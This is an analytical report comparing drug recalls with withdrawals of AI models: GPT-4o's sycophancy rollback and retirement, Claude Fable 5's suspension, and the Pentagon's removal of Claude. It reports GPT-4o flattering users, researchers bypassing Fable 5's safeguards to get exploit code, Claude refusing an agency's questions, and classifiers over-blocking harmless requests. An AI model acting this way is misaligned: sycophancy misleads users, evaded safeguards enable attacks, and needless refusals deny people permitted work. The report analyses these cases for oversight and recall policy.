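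Recalls of the most dangerous products, known as Class I, lasted longest because manufacturers needed two and a half times as long to complete them as Class III recalls. A second FDA office must also agree to terminate a Class I recall, but that can't explain much of the difference, because the wait between completion and termination was about the same in every class. Officials also attributed long recalls to manufacturers that left out required information and to faults whose root cause took a long time to find.

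Individual device recalls took from 33 to 1,242 business days. The median was 610 for Class I, 457 for Class II and 416 for Class III. These figures are probably too low, because 62 per cent of the recalls were still ongoing when GAO checked, and manufacturers had begun 880 of those before October 2022. No recall in the sample could have lasted much more than five years.

For drugs, termination is an even worse measure of when people stop using the product, because tablets, unlike recalled cars, get used up. A patient who receives a 90-day supply the day before a recall and takes the tablets daily will finish them within three months, even without hearing about the recall. On average, the FDA will terminate the recall about a year after that. Use can last longer if people keep the drug for occasional use, as with painkillers, or if a pharmacy misses the notice and keeps dispensing it.

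The 1.3 years therefore mostly measures how long the case stays open, and using it as a reversal time would be a mistake. Better figures are scarce. Annema, Derijks and colleagues had no complete list of recalls that affected patients, so for *Impact of Drug Recalls on Patients in The Netherlands* they assembled one from the records of two hospitals and a pharmacists' association.

### Rofecoxib

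Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx, mainly for arthritis and acute pain. It is a COX-2 inhibitor, a class of painkillers that were supposed to cause less stomach damage than older drugs such as naproxen. More than 80 million people took it. The dates below come from *Early Identification* and *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the second of which reconstructs the case.

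| Date | Event | Time before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | Merck starts to sell rofecoxib | 5 years 4 months |
| June 2000 | The FDA receives the VIGOR trial, with more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen | 4 years 3 months |
| April 2002 | The label gains a warning about heart attacks and strokes | 2 years 5 months |
| September 2004 | The APPROVe trial shows a higher risk than with a placebo | Less than a month |
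| 30 September 2004 | Merck withdraws the drug | 0 |

VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen in just over 8,000 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5 per cent of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, or about 20 people and 4 people if the groups were equal in size. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. VIGOR could not rule this out because it had no placebo group to show which drug had changed the risk. But to account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four-fifths of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

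Other researchers raised concerns in 2001. In 2002 an analysis that included unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports found a statistically significant increase in serious heart and circulation problems, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. The FDA had received the VIGOR data two years earlier, so the delay was in publishing and analysing them. APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial, settled the question in 2004 when it found a higher risk after 18 months of treatment, though it was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel.

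Merck withdrew rofecoxib in the same month. It said it could have kept selling the drug with a stronger warning, but chose to withdraw it because other treatments were available. The announcement stopped new sales, and patients who took the tablets every day would have run out within a few months at most, even if they ignored the news. But 51 months had passed since the FDA received the VIGOR results, about four-fifths of the time the drug was on sale. An earlier decision would have greatly reduced the number of people harmed, unlike a much faster withdrawal procedure, which would have made almost no difference.

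The number of people harmed is uncertain. APPROVe found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes for every 1,000 patients without a history of heart disease. *Early Identification* multiplies this rate by 80 million users to suggest that there could have been 1.3 million extra cases. The true number is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that everyone took rofecoxib for as long as the trial patients did, and many took it only briefly. Short courses may also have been unsafe. *Cardiovascular Risk with Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* reviewed seven studies of people who had just started rofecoxib, and five found a higher risk within 30 days.

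### What patients took instead of rofecoxib

Losing rofecoxib was painful for some patients but rarely dangerous, and many could have taken an ordinary painkiller instead. Australian guidelines recommended COX-2 inhibitors only for people with a high risk of stomach trouble, but *An observational study of the discrediting of COX-2 NSAIDs in Australia* reports that about 250,000 Australians were taking them at the peak in 2004, which suggests that doctors were ignoring the guidelines.

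Before the withdrawal, rofecoxib and its closest rival, celecoxib, made up over half of anti-inflammatory painkiller use in Australia. *Actions following adverse drug events* found in Australian prescribing data that celecoxib prescriptions rose at first after the withdrawal, then fell sharply over the following months, while prescriptions for a third drug, meloxicam, grew. Doctors seem to have first moved patients to the nearest equivalent and then begun to suspect the whole class.

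In the review of heart risks, four of eight studies of celecoxib found a higher risk within 30 days of starting the drug, as did three of four studies of ibuprofen and three of four of diclofenac, two older painkillers. Among the less-studied drugs, etoricoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, had the highest risk, though this result was based on few cases. A doctor who switched a patient from rofecoxib to a substitute in October 2004 therefore couldn't assume that the danger had gone, but these findings don't mean that the substitutes were as dangerous as rofecoxib.

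Some patients had to switch again. Australia began to subsidise a new COX-2 inhibitor, lumiracoxib, in the second half of 2006, and it was soon as widely used as celecoxib or meloxicam. It was withdrawn just over a year later because it could damage the liver. A new substitute has the shortest safety record, so some of its risks may still be undiscovered.

### Valsartan

Valsartan was recalled because of an impurity, not because of the drug itself. In 2012 Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that made the active ingredient for other companies' tablets, changed its manufacturing process. The change apparently introduced NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, which routine tests of each batch did not detect. *Understanding the molecular–pharmaceutical basis of sartan recalls focusing on valsartan* reports that the impurity was found by chance in 2018, during other tests. By then patients could have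 been taking contaminated tablets for six years.

In Germany the first recalls affected about 40 per cent of valsartan patients, according to *Hypertension trials update*. The European Medicines Agency estimated the danger on cautious assumptions. If 100,000 patients had taken Zhejiang Huahai's valsartan at the highest dose every day for six years, the impurity might cause 22 extra cancers over their lifetimes. If the risk is proportional to the amount taken, one more month on the tablets adds

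22 / 72 ≈ 0.3

cancers per 100,000 patients, or about one in every 330,000. A patient with heart failure who stopped treatment for a month could easily run a greater risk than that. This is why it made sense to tell patients to carry on with tablets that nobody was allowed to sell. The FDA put these recalls in Class II, where serious harm is possible but unlikely.

A recall's depth can be limited to pharmacies, so that patients keep the tablets they already have. *Drug shortages in Israel, revisited* describes how Israel's health ministry did this with Mylan's valsartan, recalling every batch from pharmacies, which stopped contaminated tablets from reaching more people. The ministry managed the recall under its procedure for drug shortages. It consulted specialists in high blood pressure, arranged with the country's four health insurers to move patients to other treatments, and left the choice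 of treatment to each patient's doctor. It had to issue four notices between July and December 2018.

### A recall that kept growing

The recall soon spread beyond Zhejiang Huahai. Once regulators and companies knew what to look for, they found the same family of impurities, called nitrosamines, in valsartan from other makers and in chemically similar blood-pressure drugs such as losartan and irbesartan. German companies recalled more than 30 products between July 2018 and March 2019. Nitrosamine recalls later extended to metformin, a diabetes drug, and varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, according to FDA's *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder*. As with Takata's airbags, the number of faulty products grew while companies were still replacing the first ones.

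This made it hard to choose a substitute. In the United States, losartan was already the most popular drug of this type, and most patients who stopped taking valsartan switched to it. Some losartan then turned out to contain nitrosamines too, so a patient who followed every instruction could have switched from one contaminated drug to another.

German patients mostly moved to candesartan. *A collaborative study of the impact of N-nitrosamines presence and ARB recall* tracked prescriptions for this group of drugs:

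- Valsartan's share of use fell from 35.9 to 17.8 per cent, and its share among new patients fell to 12.4 per cent.
- Valsartan patients switched to another drug about 30 times as often as before.
- The last German recall of valsartan came in December 2018, but its share of use did not settle until the summer of 2019.

Valsartan lost half of its share, although the first recalls had affected only about 40 per cent of its patients. Later recalls may account for the difference, but some people whose tablets were clean probably switched too. Those who stayed on valsartan could get it from makers whose tablets had tested clean, and more of these tablets became available as testing continued.

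*Impact of angiotensin receptor blocker product recalls on antihypertensive prescribing in Germany* found that total prescriptions for these drugs rose from 2018 to 2019, with no sign of under-treatment across the population. The paper describes this as surprising, because other recalls and safety warnings had left patients under-treated. But prescription totals could rise even if thousands of people missed a few weeks of tablets, and they don't show whether anyone's blood pressure went up after the change.

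Germany was also lucky that its substitute, candesartan, was already widely used. Before the recalls, Germans took 57.7 daily doses of candesartan per 1,000 people and 39.0 of valsartan. If 40 per cent of the valsartan had to be replaced, candesartan's makers needed to supply another 15.6 doses, or about 27 per cent more. If candesartan's sales had been a tenth as large, they would have needed to produce almost four times as much as before.

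### How the supply of substitutes sets the pace

Whether users should stop at once depends on two rates of harm. Let *f* be the harm a user suffers per day by continuing with the faulty product, and *s* the harm per day of having nothing. If *f* is greater than *s*, everybody should stop immediately, as rofecoxib's users did. If *s* is greater, they should carry on until a substitute arrives. With a wait of *W* days, the harm to each user is then

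*fW*,

and the supplier can reduce it only by shortening the wait. For valsartan, a faster recall notice would have achieved little while clean tablets were scarce.

Suppose a million patients need a replacement drug, and its makers can take on another 100,000 patients each month. T50 is then 5 months and T90 is 9 months, however urgent the recall. Now suppose that after six months inspectors find the same impurity in tablets from makers that provided half of the new supply. Of the 600,000 patients who have switched, 300,000 have to switch again, so 700,000 are now waiting. The remaining makers can take on only 50,000 patients a month, so the reversal takes another 14 months, or 20 in total instead of 10. These numbers are invented, but the valsartan recall did spread to losartan, which shows that the situation is realistic.

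Real shortages can last longer than that. ASPE (2025), a research office of the US health department, found that shortages of injectable drugs lasted a median of 4.6 years in data from 2018 to 2023. A drug on a shortage list may still be available in small amounts, so patients don't necessarily go without it the whole time.

An AI model can also share faults with its earlier versions, and with a rival's model if the two companies used similar training data or methods. In the nitrosamine recalls, companies could test tablets for a known chemical and soon learn which were safe. A customer replacing a dangerous AI model might have no such test, and would then have to trust the substitute or wait.

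## Switching off a hosted AI model: GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

Nobody can keep using a hosted AI model once its supplier stops running it, whereas a patient can finish withdrawn tablets at home. In April 2025 OpenAI took about a day to replace a faulty version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every user of its newest model, Claude Fable 5, in under five hours. These withdrawals were much easier than removing a model that firms have built around for years, because both companies could offer a model that customers had been using only days earlier.

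### Apps, programming interfaces and resellers

A hosted model runs in data centres owned by its developer or a cloud company. Most people reach it through an app, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. Software firms connect their own programs through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and receive the answer. Many businesses buy access from a cloud company they already use. When Fable 5 came out, AWS (2026) offered it through Amazon Bedrock, which AWS runs, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs.

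Every request from a program names a model. The name can specify a pinned version, which is a fixed release of a model, usually with a date in its name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Other names refer to different models over time, such as "chat-latest", which refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI recommends using names other than "chat-latest" for products in regular use.

Pinning protects a customer from unexpected changes, such as a new answer format that might break a program that reads the answers, but it doesn't protect against the model's withdrawal. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests for a retired Claude model fail with a 404 error, the code that web servers return for a missing page. Moving names make reversal faster, because an application that uses one keeps working when the developer changes the model behind it, but also riskier, because the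 application's owner may not have tested the new model.

The developer can stop service by every route because it either controls the computers that answer the requests or can ask the cloud companies that control them to stop.

### The April 2025 rollback

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times after the model's launch in May 2024. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

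| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 | Every user has it |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and changes its instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback to the previous version |
| About Tuesday 29 | The rollback is complete |

On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery while engineers prepared the slower rollback, much as Google's red button turned off one check without replacing the whole program. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. If OpenAI decided to reverse the update when it changed the prompt, the reversal took between one and two days. Users had nothing to install or test,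 and the previous version had been running until that week.

Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but it did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI thinks training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A supplier that relies on complaints could therefore easily miss a fault that its users like.

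### The removal that users reversed

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. This was a routine replacement, not a response to a fault. On 8 August, the programmer Willison pointed out that people who relied on the model for personal advice had lost it without warning. After strong protests, OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Programs that used GPT-4o through the API were unaffected.

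According to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers protested because they needed more time to move particular work, such as generating creative ideas, to another model, and others because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. More time solves the first problem, but the second is harder because a new model may lack the features a user is attached to. The Decoder notes that people had grown attached to GPT-4o's eagerness to please. OpenAI had rolled back an extreme form of that trait in April.

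Some users went on to organise a campaign, #keep4o, and issued a press release demanding that OpenAI restore the model, publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and apologise. If OpenAI published the weights, it would permanently give up central control of the model. Developers also object to retirements, though usually on practical grounds. On OpenAI's community forum, developers have asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until another model behaves the same way, and complained that losing an image model could spoil the look of a game.

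Protests and forum posts can't show how common such attachment is, since contented users have no reason to write them. Still, they are a source of delay that the other precedents lack. Car owners who ignored the Takata recall letters, for example, didn't campaign to keep their airbags. The supplier of a hosted model can overrule its users, so their resistance mostly affects whether it decides to withdraw the model and whether it sticks to that decision. OpenAI might have held firm in August if GPT-4o had been dangerous, but it would have faced the same protests from people who didn't believe the model was dangerous.

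### The final retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI said that by January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That share probably understates how much the model mattered to the people who could use it. OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1 per cent counts everybody on ChatGPT, the share among subscribers was higher. Applying the 0.1 per cent to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 gives half a million people, though this combines a daily share with an older weekly total.

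OpenAI withdrew access to GPT-4o one route at a time. This table combines the January announcement with two editions of OpenAI's list of retirements (*Deprecations* and a later page). It leaves out the speech and image versions.

| Route | Notice given | Last day or shutdown | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| API, moving name "chatgpt-4o-latest" | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
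| API, version of May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| API, versions of August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

OpenAI automatically moved ChatGPT conversations to newer models. But business and education customers who had built custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, could keep using GPT-4o in them until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

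Different dates for different routes confused some customers. On 14 February, the day after the ChatGPT retirement, Patel (2026), in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, asked whether OpenAI's dates also applied to Microsoft's cloud, because he had to switch "before my prod goes down". ("Prod" is the live version of a product.)

The first removal was in August 2025, and the shutdown is planned for January 2027, about 17 months later. The sequence shows how many separate withdrawals one model can require. OpenAI was in no hurry, so the 17 months are not an estimate of how long an emergency withdrawal would take.

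### How much notice developers give

| Product | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI API, specialised variants | 3 months |
| OpenAI API, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |

OpenAI may retire a model sooner for safety or legal reasons, in which case it promises only as much notice as it reasonably can. The last GPT-4o versions in the API were due to get three months' notice, although the minimum for generally available models is six. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference in its list, and one developer complained on the forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Notice inside ChatGPT is often shorter. In its release notes, OpenAI gave subscribers 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

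An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* set the minimum notice at six months. The first Claude models had 63 days' notice in 2024, Claude 3 Opus had 189 in 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 61 in 2026. Anthropic e-mails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages.

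These periods roughly indicate how long suppliers expect customers to take to switch models when nothing is wrong. Many customers take longer, as the late moves in Kim's sample show, so a supplier that withdraws a model without notice should expect many of them to begin the switch unprepared.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, to find and repair security flaws. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and Anthropic had added classifiers to it, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with dangerous tasks such as cyberattacks.

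Researchers at Amazon found a way round those safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to media reports that Fortune (2026) summarised. The next day the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

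| Eastern time | Event | Time since the order arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The order arrives | 0 |
| 12 June, 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 12 June, 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| 12 June, by 10 pm | Both models are offline | Under 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | 18 days |
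| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own platforms | 19 days |

The arrival time comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the 10 pm limit from another Fortune article (2026). The monitoring service IsDown copied the two notices in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The notices show only when the suspension was announced, so Anthropic may have cut off some users earlier. A person close to Anthropic told The Irish Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). If so, AWS was still announcing the withdrawal more than two hours after the deadline.

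The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the effect "a global kill switch". O'Brien and colleagues had proposed blocking particular users as a milder correction than a full shutdown, but a supplier can do that only if it already has the information to tell users apart.

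### Whether the suspension was justified

Officials believed the Amazon method unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). Another senior official complained that Anthropic had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic disputed parts of that account and said its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

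Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known flaws. In its view, no developer could release a new model if such a finding justified a recall, because nobody knows how to make a model's safeguards perfect. It also complained that the order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

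If those tests are accurate, they answer the specific report well. But Anthropic ran them itself and had much to lose from a long suspension, and the government has not published its evidence. Rozenshtein judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The government acted on Amazon's warning in about a day, whereas Merck kept selling rofecoxib for 51 months after the first strong sign of a heart attack risk. A fast decision on thin evidence will sometimes withdraw a safe product, which does less harm when customers can easily return to an earlier one.

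### What happened to customers

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, and AWS told its customers they could keep using them. A firm that had just switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 could probably switch back by changing the model name in its settings, if it had not yet redesigned its product around Fable 5.

Programs that nobody changed stopped working. Netlify, which hosts websites, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to AI models. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), a copy of Netlify's notices, shows that requests for Fable 5 were failing on the morning of 13 June. Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned. Netlify may have removed the model from the gateway or just stopped posting updates, so the two days can't be used as a recovery time.

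The State of AI, an industry news site, reported that sessions in progress ended in errors and that new requests went to a weaker model. Netlify's notice shows that this rerouting did not cover every way of accessing the model, and it may have happened only in Anthropic's own apps. The suspension's switch-off time is known, but its T50 and T90 are not, because Anthropic has not published how many businesses had built on Fable 5 or how quickly they recovered.

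Service returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft regained access "soon after", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

Fable 5 behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, and some users complained that the model had become worse. The model's name in the API was still "claude-fable-5", but pinning a model's name does not keep its safeguards the same, so a customer that had tested its product in June had reason to test it again in July.

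### Models that have been in use for years

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was suspended. Firms had time to try it out, but hardly enough to do the kind of testing that Casey and colleagues describe, and staff would still have remembered how they worked before. Its suspension is therefore weak evidence about how long it takes to withdraw a model in long use. The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows that this can take months in even one organisation.

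GPT-4o is a better example of long use. Its last text versions in the API were due to shut down two years and eight months after its launch, along with the versions that customers had fine-tuned. Those customers may not be able to train a replacement, because OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. New customers lost access to it in May 2026, and existing customers were due to lose it on 6 January 2027, eight days before the GPT-4o shutdown. Without fine-tuning, customers would have to rewrite their instructions to get similar results from a general model, or find another supplier.

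Developers also retire earlier versions while a newer model is in use. Three days after suspending Fable 5, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, the date it had announced in April. Anthropic preserves the weights of every model it has released publicly, so it could bring one back, but the cost of serving models rises roughly with their number. In an emergency, it would have to find computing capacity for the old model when newer ones were already using most of what it had.

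Even Opus 4.8 might not have remained available as a substitute. Anthropic defended Fable 5 mainly by arguing that Opus 4.8 could do the same things. If the government had treated that ability as the danger, Anthropic would have had to withdraw Opus 4.8 too. Customers who then looked elsewhere would have found the same ability in GPT-5.5 and in Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model, according to Anthropic's tests.

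## Removing an AI model from an organisation: the Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 after customers had used it for only three days. The American military, by contrast, had been using Claude for more than a year when President Trump ordered it to stop on 27 February 2026. The Pentagon announced 220 days later that it had done so. Anthropic kept serving the model, so staff could keep using it while they replaced it. The 220 days are a rare measurement of how long a large organisation took to stop using a model it had built around, but they include paperwork and deliberate delay as well as technical work.

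### The dispute

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and for a long time Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified networks. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. Anthropic added that, as far as it knew, the restrictions had never affected a mission. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use but had to be free to use the model for every lawful purpose, and that a supplier should have no veto over military operations.

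Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, also feared that the model might refuse a request during a battle. Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Michael's alarm began when Anthropic asked Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies the military, whether soldiers had used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the question routine.

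When talks failed, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk, which bars military contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon. Many of the people who had to carry out the order thought Claude was the best model available, so they had less reason to hurry than owners of cars with dangerous airbags.

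### From the order to the announcement

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban and the six-month phase-out | 0 |
| 3 or 5 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk | 4 or 6 |
| 6 March | A Pentagon memo sets a deadline of 180 days (2 September) | 7 |
| 2 April | A second memo starts the 180 days again (29 September) | 34 |
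| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | 83 |
| 27 August | The original six months end, and a California court rules for Anthropic | 181 |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% has moved | 195 |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon | 210 |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

Reports differ on the day of the designation. Air Force Times, carrying a Reuters report, gives 3 March, and CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* gives 5 March. Both are probably right, because the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) dates Hegseth's decision to 3 March, and the Pentagon seems to have notified Anthropic two days later.

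The deadline also moved. The 5 October announcement came 39 days after the original six-month deadline, but only six days after the later one in the second memo, which Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) made public.

The courts reached opposite results because Hegseth had used two different laws. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that the California judge, Rita Lin, found the designation under one of them to be "unlawful retaliation". The appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one, holding that this law doesn't require the supplier to have hostile intentions. Steptoe notes that the government had shown that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*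 (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved those refusals.

It is hard to be sure that use ended on 5 October. The Pentagon issued its statement in reply to a question from the BBC, whose report MyJoyOnline republished. Several people familiar with the matter had told the BBC that the military was still using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Two other statements that use had ended are not independent checks. The Pentagon repeated its own statement to MeriTalk, and Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that the military had already replaced Claude (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

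Michael's progress reports raise a similar problem. In late August he claimed that the department had removed over 90 per cent of Anthropic's software, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. On 10 September he told Vincent and other reporters that "about 90%" had moved (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). It is unclear from either report whether he was counting systems, users or contracts. If his figures are accurate, T90 was about six months and the last tenth needed another four to six weeks. That tail is short compared with those of Log4j and the car recalls, perhaps because the Pentagon could order its own staff to switch.

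Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The designation was still in force on 20 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, and there was no public report by then that the Pentagon had resumed using Claude.

### What the Pentagon had to replace

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* puts the swap itself at minutes, and quotes a source close to Palantir who said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". This is believable, since a program that sends text to one model can usually send it to another. But somebody must first approve the new model for the network, and the swap doesn't change anything staff had built for the old one.

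Much of that was in Maven, a Palantir platform that collects satellite images, drone footage and other data to help analysts identify targets. Maven already had tens of thousands of users in 2024, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Claude sifted intelligence reports for Maven and helped pick out potential targets. Developers had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated steps). CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, another Reuters report, quotes a source who expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software. Palantir had to replace the model while the Pentagon was making Maven a permanent programme for all the armed forces.

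Staff elsewhere had set up their own agents, AI programs that carry out a task in several steps, to search large amounts of data. Developers told Reuters they would lose these agents when they changed models. An official said some staff had gone back to searching datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

Users had also learned Claude's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. By her account, the riskiest period comes just after the switch, when a simple count of users moved off Claude would already include them.

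#### Approval for classified networks

A replacement had to be recertified before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that recertification could take 12 to 18 months. At that pace, the Pentagon would have finished between February and August 2027.

If the Pentagon's announcement is accurate, the whole process took about seven months. One reason it didn't take longer is that some approvals came early. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had received permission to work in classified settings in the same week as Trump's order, and OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. Saunders may also have had a bigger job in mind, since Maven stayed in place and only the model inside it changed. Vincent calls the migration "fast-tracked", so officials may have shortened the usual checks. In that case,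 an organisation whose regulator insists on the full procedure would probably take longer.

#### Contractors

Contractors had to find Claude before they could remove it. As with Log4j, a firm may not know that one of its programs relies on Claude, Breaking Defense points out. But these contractors also had to certify the removal. Franklin Turner, a lawyer who advises contractors, said most vendors would find it really hard to certify that Anthropic was gone from their whole supply chain, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*.

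The scope of the ban complicated this. Hegseth at first forbade contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on its own contracts. A firm could then keep Claude in its accounts department but had to remove it from a missile project. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors to be ready to document that separation and to check what their subcontractors use.

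The Pentagon's statement of 5 October covered the department's own use of Claude. The department has given no completion rate for contractors, so the 220-day figure excludes them, though their use was probably the hardest to trace.

#### Whether the work recovered

Reversal also requires that whatever depended on the model works again, and accounts of this conflict. Sankar said that the change had no operational impact. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's model Grok far faster than either. Earlier in the phase-out, a contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The models may have improved in between, but none of the three sources offered measurements. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven, so both had reason to describe the move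 as a success, and the contractor was one anonymous person.

### Other agencies under the same order

Trump's order covered civilian agencies too, and some finished within days. Most of this table comes from FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, which collected the agencies' responses shortly after the order. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* identified the State Department's new model.

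| User | What it used Claude for | Substitute | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Programming, by about 100 engineers | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with Grok on trial | Moved "easily" within days |
| State Department | StateChat, a chatbot with thousands of users | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Chose a substitute within days |
| Office of Personnel Management | A trial of summarising and drafting | None needed yet | Stopped shortly after the order |
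| Health and Human Services | Staff access, and some applications | Not yet chosen | Cut off staff access at once, then waited for guidance on the applications |
| NASA | One trial chatbot and one planned chatbot | No clear alternative | Promised to meet the six-month deadline |
| Pentagon, including Maven | Intelligence, targeting and programming | OpenAI, xAI, Google and open models | Announced the end of use after 220 days |

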